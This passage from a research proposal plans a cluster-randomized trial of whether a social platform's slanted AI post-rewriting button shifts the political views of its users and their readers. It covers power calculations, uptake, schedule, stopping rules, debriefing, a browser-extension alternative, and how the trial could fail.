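- The overall effect compares everyone surveyed in the 200 treated clusters with everyone surveyed in the control clusters.
- The direct effect compares people with the unfiltered and filtered versions inside the treated clusters. They live among the same posts, so the difference mainly reflects the writer effect.
- The spillover effect compares people with the filtered version in treated clusters with people in control clusters, who have the same button but read fewer slanted posts.

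The overall effect equals the spillover effect plus 0.8 times the direct effect.

### The power calculation

The calculation assumes that the baseline survey explains half the variance in people's final answers (*R*² = 0.5) and that the remaining variation has a correlation of 0.01 within clusters. As before, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. Baird and colleagues derived standard errors for designs in which some clusters have no treated users and others have a fixed share of users treated.

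For the overall effect, 20,000 people in each group and 100 people per cluster give

2.8 × √(0.5 × (1 + 99 × 0.01) × (1/20,000 + 1/20,000)) = 0.028 SD.

For the direct effect, the treated clusters contain 16,000 surveyed people with the unfiltered version and 4,000 with the filtered one. Whatever the people in a cluster have in common cancels out, which leaves 99% of the remaining variance:

2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.99 × (1/16,000 + 1/4,000)) = 0.035 SD.

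For the spillover effect, the same 4,000 people face 20,000 in the control clusters, and differences between clusters no longer cancel:

2.8 × √(0.5 × [0.01 × (1/200 + 1/200) + 0.99 × (1/4,000 + 1/20,000)]) = 0.039 SD.

Changing the assumptions gives quite different results:

| Assumption | Overall | Direct | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Correlation within clusters is 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
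| Baseline explains a quarter of the variance | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| Only 50 people per cluster finish | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| Half of those surveyed in treated clusters have each version | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.031 |

The last row shows an easy improvement. Survey participants are so few in each cluster that the company can give the unfiltered version to only half of them and still give it to 80% of everyone else. Researchers then reweight the answers to calculate the overall effect.

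Lowering the share below 80% would also even out the groups, but it would weaken the spillovers. If spillovers grow in proportion to the share of users with the unfiltered version, the smallest reader effect the original design can detect is one that would reach 0.049 SD if everyone had that version. With a share of 50%, this minimum rises to 0.062 SD.

These calculations test each comparison separately at the usual 5% significance level. All three comparisons should count as main results, because a direct effect and an opposite spillover could cancel out. Dividing that level by three to account for the three tests raises the minimum detectable effects in the original design to 0.032, 0.040 and 0.046 SD.

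Two methods papers could help refine the plan. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) has formulas for the number of clusters such experiments need, which would provide a cross-check. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) describes how to choose the assignment and analysis together to get more power from the same sample.

### Would enough people use the button?

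If 20% of participants use the button on an issue, and the unfiltered version shifts them 0.2 SD further than the filtered one would, the average direct effect across all participants is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 SD. The trial has about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% significance level. If only 2% use the button, the average is 0.004 SD, and the chance of a significant result is about 6%, compared with 5% if there were no effect.

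The shift of 0.2 SD is optimistic. Jakesch and colleagues found shifts of about that size, but they compared a deliberately slanted assistant with no assistant. Here, the slant is unintentional and the comparison group also has a button. If the true difference between the versions is 0.1 SD, even 20% use produces a difference of only 0.02 SD.

Averaging each participant's answers on the eight slanted issues makes a small shift easier to detect, because the average varies less than a single answer. If people's answers on different issues have a correlation of 0.2, the SD of the average is about 0.55 times that of one answer. A shift of 0.02 SD on every issue then becomes 0.036 SD on the average, just enough to detect without the stricter standard. If the shift among users is 0.2 SD, about 10% of participants would have to use the button on each issue to produce that 0.02 SD shift.

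Ten per cent may still be too high. Change.org's tool was popular, but everyone using its petition form had come to write about a cause. LinkedIn's rewriting button was not popular, even though the company promoted it on every post, according to Engadget. Joos and colleagues searched 544,445 ChatGPT conversations in English and found only 53 in which someone asked for changes to an existing social media post, about one in 10,000. This figure doesn't predict how many people would use the button, because it counts conversations rather than people and because pressing a button is easier than pasting a post into a chatbot. But for a random sample of users, 2% per issue seems more realistic than 20%.

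The trial can still measure the writer effect if few people use the button. Since the two versions are identical on other subjects, researchers can compare only the people who press it on one of the twelve issues. If 10% of participants press it on at least one slanted issue, the treated clusters contain about 1,600 such people with the unfiltered version and 400 with the filtered one. The minimum detectable effect on the issue they first wrote about is

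2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.99 × (1/1,600 + 1/400)) = 0.11 SD.

The trial could then detect a shift of 0.2 SD among users, even though the average shift across all participants would be too small to detect. But if that average is only 0.004 SD, the writer effect alone would hardly change public opinion during the trial.

Before paying for surveys, the company should release the button in a few clusters outside the trial for a month and measure the share of people who use it on each issue. If that share is close to 2%, the researchers should recruit people who often post about these issues.

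### Schedule and outcomes

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Four months before launch | Researchers audit both versions, choose the twelve issues and run the pilot |
| Six to two weeks before | An outside polling company recruits participants and runs the baseline survey |
| Two weeks before | The company starts recording activity, and researchers register the final analysis plan |
| Launch | The company assigns clusters and users and switches the button on |
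| Every week | Researchers run both versions on a fixed set of drafts to check that the slant has not changed |
| Week 6 | A random tenth of participants answer a short safety survey |
| Weeks 11 and 12 | All participants answer the main survey while the versions still differ |
| End of week 12 | Everyone gets the filtered version |
| Week 18 | Participants answer a follow-up survey |

Twelve weeks should be long enough for people to get used to the button. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in a feed algorithm. The follow-up then shows whether any shift lasts six weeks after the slant is removed.

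The main outcome is participants' average support, from 0 to 100, for positions on the eight slanted issues. On every issue, a higher score means more support for the side the unfiltered version slants towards. Participants also rate the four comparison issues. For the secondary outcomes, they write a paragraph in a plain text box, divide five dollars between two opposing charities and rate their feelings towards each party.

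The researchers should register blank versions of their main tables with the plan, as Allcott and colleagues did. Allcott's team paid participants $5 for the baseline survey and $20 for each later one. At those rates, a baseline survey of 48,400 people and two later surveys of 40,000 each would cost about $1.8 million, not counting the short survey in week 6.

### Stopping and debriefing

Three people from outside both the company and the research team review the safety survey. They stop the trial if opinion on any slanted issue has moved by more than 0.1 SD, which would turn an even split into about 54–46. With ten people surveyed in each cluster, the standard error is about 0.023 SD. If the true shift were 0.04 SD on every issue, the risk of a false alarm would be at most about 4%. A result that looks statistically significant is not a reason to stop early, because repeated checks would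 increase the chance of a false positive.

If the weekly audit shows that the slant gap has stayed below half of its registered value for more than two weeks, the company restores the original model and extends the trial by the time lost. If it can't restore the model, the main analysis ends on the day the gap closed.

Participants consent without learning which issues are slanted. Immediately after the main survey, a random half receive a full debriefing, and the others receive it after the follow-up survey. Comparing the two halves in week 18 tests whether the debriefing reverses any shift. The consent form should mention the possible six-week delay.

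The company also announces the trial publicly before launch, lets anyone switch the button off, and publishes the results where users will see them.

### Agreeing in advance on what the results mean

The company and the researchers sign a table of interpretations before the launch, so that neither can choose a convenient reading later.

| Pattern | Direct effect | Spillover effect | Comparison issues | Agreed meaning |
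|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer effect only | Towards the slant | About zero | No shift | The unfiltered version changes the views of its users, but their posts do not noticeably change readers' views |
| Reader effect only | About zero | Towards the slant | No shift | Slanted posts change readers' views, and a trial that randomized individual users would have missed this |
| Both | Towards the slant | Towards the slant | No shift | A full release would move opinion further than the direct effect suggests |
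| Opposite effects | Towards the slant | Away from the slant | No shift | Users move towards the tool's side and readers react against it, so average opinion may hardly change |
| Neither | About zero | About zero | No shift | Over twelve weeks, the choice of version makes little difference to average opinion |
| Movement on comparison issues | Any | Any | Shift | Something besides slant affected the answers, such as tone, dropout or chatbot-written responses |

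"About zero" means that the result passes an equivalence test, with limits of 0.03 SD for the overall effect and 0.04 SD for the other two. If the true effects are zero, the chance of passing is between 77% and 88%, depending on the comparison. A null result that fails the test counts as inconclusive.

A reader effect is plausible even without a writer effect, because small amounts of text can influence an audience. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), researchers paid to show Facebook posts to new audiences, with two comments from real users already attached. The opinions in those comments changed how people engaged with the posts, most strongly in conservative areas. The trial would still need its surveys, because engagement doesn't measure whether people changed their minds.

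If opinion moves on the comparison issues, the researchers can claim an effect of slant only if opinion moves detectably further on the slanted issues. If chance errors were independent across issues, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.025 SD in direct effects between the issues with the largest gap and those with none.

### A cheaper trial without the platform

An independent team could test the writer effect with volunteers and a browser extension. The extension would add the researchers' own "improve" button to the social network's text box and randomly give each volunteer the filtered or unfiltered version for four weeks. The team would control the model and its hidden instructions, so the company could not change them during the trial.

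The participants should be people who already post about politics from a computer. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to experiments with browser extensions, recommends a short screening survey to check that participants normally encounter whatever the study changes. It cites research finding that 1% of Twitter users consumed 80% of the fake news there in 2016. Political writing is probably also concentrated among a small group, so a random sample would contain few useful participants.

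With 1,000 people finishing in each group and a baseline that explains half of the variance, the trial could detect an average effect of 0.09 SD. If half of the participants used the button on an issue and shifted by 0.2 SD, the average effect would be 0.10 SD. The team could again estimate the effect on users more precisely by comparing only those who had pressed the button on one of the issues.

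Keeping participants is harder than finding them. In the five-system experiment by Stray and colleagues, only 22% of people who installed the extension answered the last survey several months later. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), the later version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues, reports that 1,663 people joined its ten-day study and about three quarters of them were in the final sample. If half of the volunteers finish a four-week study, the team needs about 4,000 people to install the extension for about 2,000 to finish.

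Recruiters should say from the start that the study involves installing software. Piccardi and colleagues thought this was one reason fewer people dropped out at one of their two recruitment companies. Paying more for the last survey might also help. When Stray and colleagues ran their last survey, 5,294 people still had the extension but only 3,739 answered, so at least 1,555 people who could still be reached did not take part.

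This trial could establish whether a writer effect occurs in posts that people choose to publish under their own accounts, and whether the effect lasts. If it found no such effect among frequent users, the much larger platform trial would be harder to justify as a test of the writer effect. The trial would not answer the questions that most concern public opinion. Nearly all readers of the volunteers' posts would be outside the study, so it could not measure the reader effect or the effect of a full release. It would not show how many ordinary users would press the button, because the team would choose frequent political writers and pay them. It also would not cover phones or reveal the slant of the platform's own tool.

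### How the platform trial could fail

If the trial fails, it will most likely be because it ends early or never starts. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems might apply if research established that AI writing tools influence opinions or votes. This gives a company with European users a legal reason to avoid finding out. A company can also withdraw the product, as LinkedIn did with its rewriting tool. A contract should require the company to keep both versions running for twelve weeks unless the outside reviewers stop the trial.

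If the trial does run, low use is the greatest threat to detecting the writer effect, and leakage is the greatest threat to detecting the reader effect. With Kuaishou's level of leakage, only about 45% of what people read would come from their own cluster. The share of posts they read from people with the unfiltered version would then differ by 0.8 × 45 = 36 percentage points between treated and control clusters. Reading only such people's posts would have to shift opinion by about 0.11 SD to produce a detectable spillover of 0.039 SD. If larger clusters raised the 45% to 70%, a shift of 0.07 SD would be enough. The trial could easily miss a smaller reader effect that still mattered politically.

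The measurements could also fail without anyone noticing at first. Stray and colleagues had to abandon one planned measure because a software fault stopped the extension from reliably recording which Facebook posts people saw. They also removed a classifier for nuance from two ranking systems after finding that it mostly detected comment length. A classifier for slant could make a similar mistake if one version of the button writes longer posts, so human raters should check it on pairs of posts of equal length before the launch.

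Text from other AI tools could weaken the contrast too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Pangram's detector flagged 30% of short LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated. If many people paste in finished posts from a chatbot, people in both groups of clusters will read much of the same AI text, whichever version of the button they have. The pilot should therefore measure how often people paste in whole posts, as well as how often they press the button.
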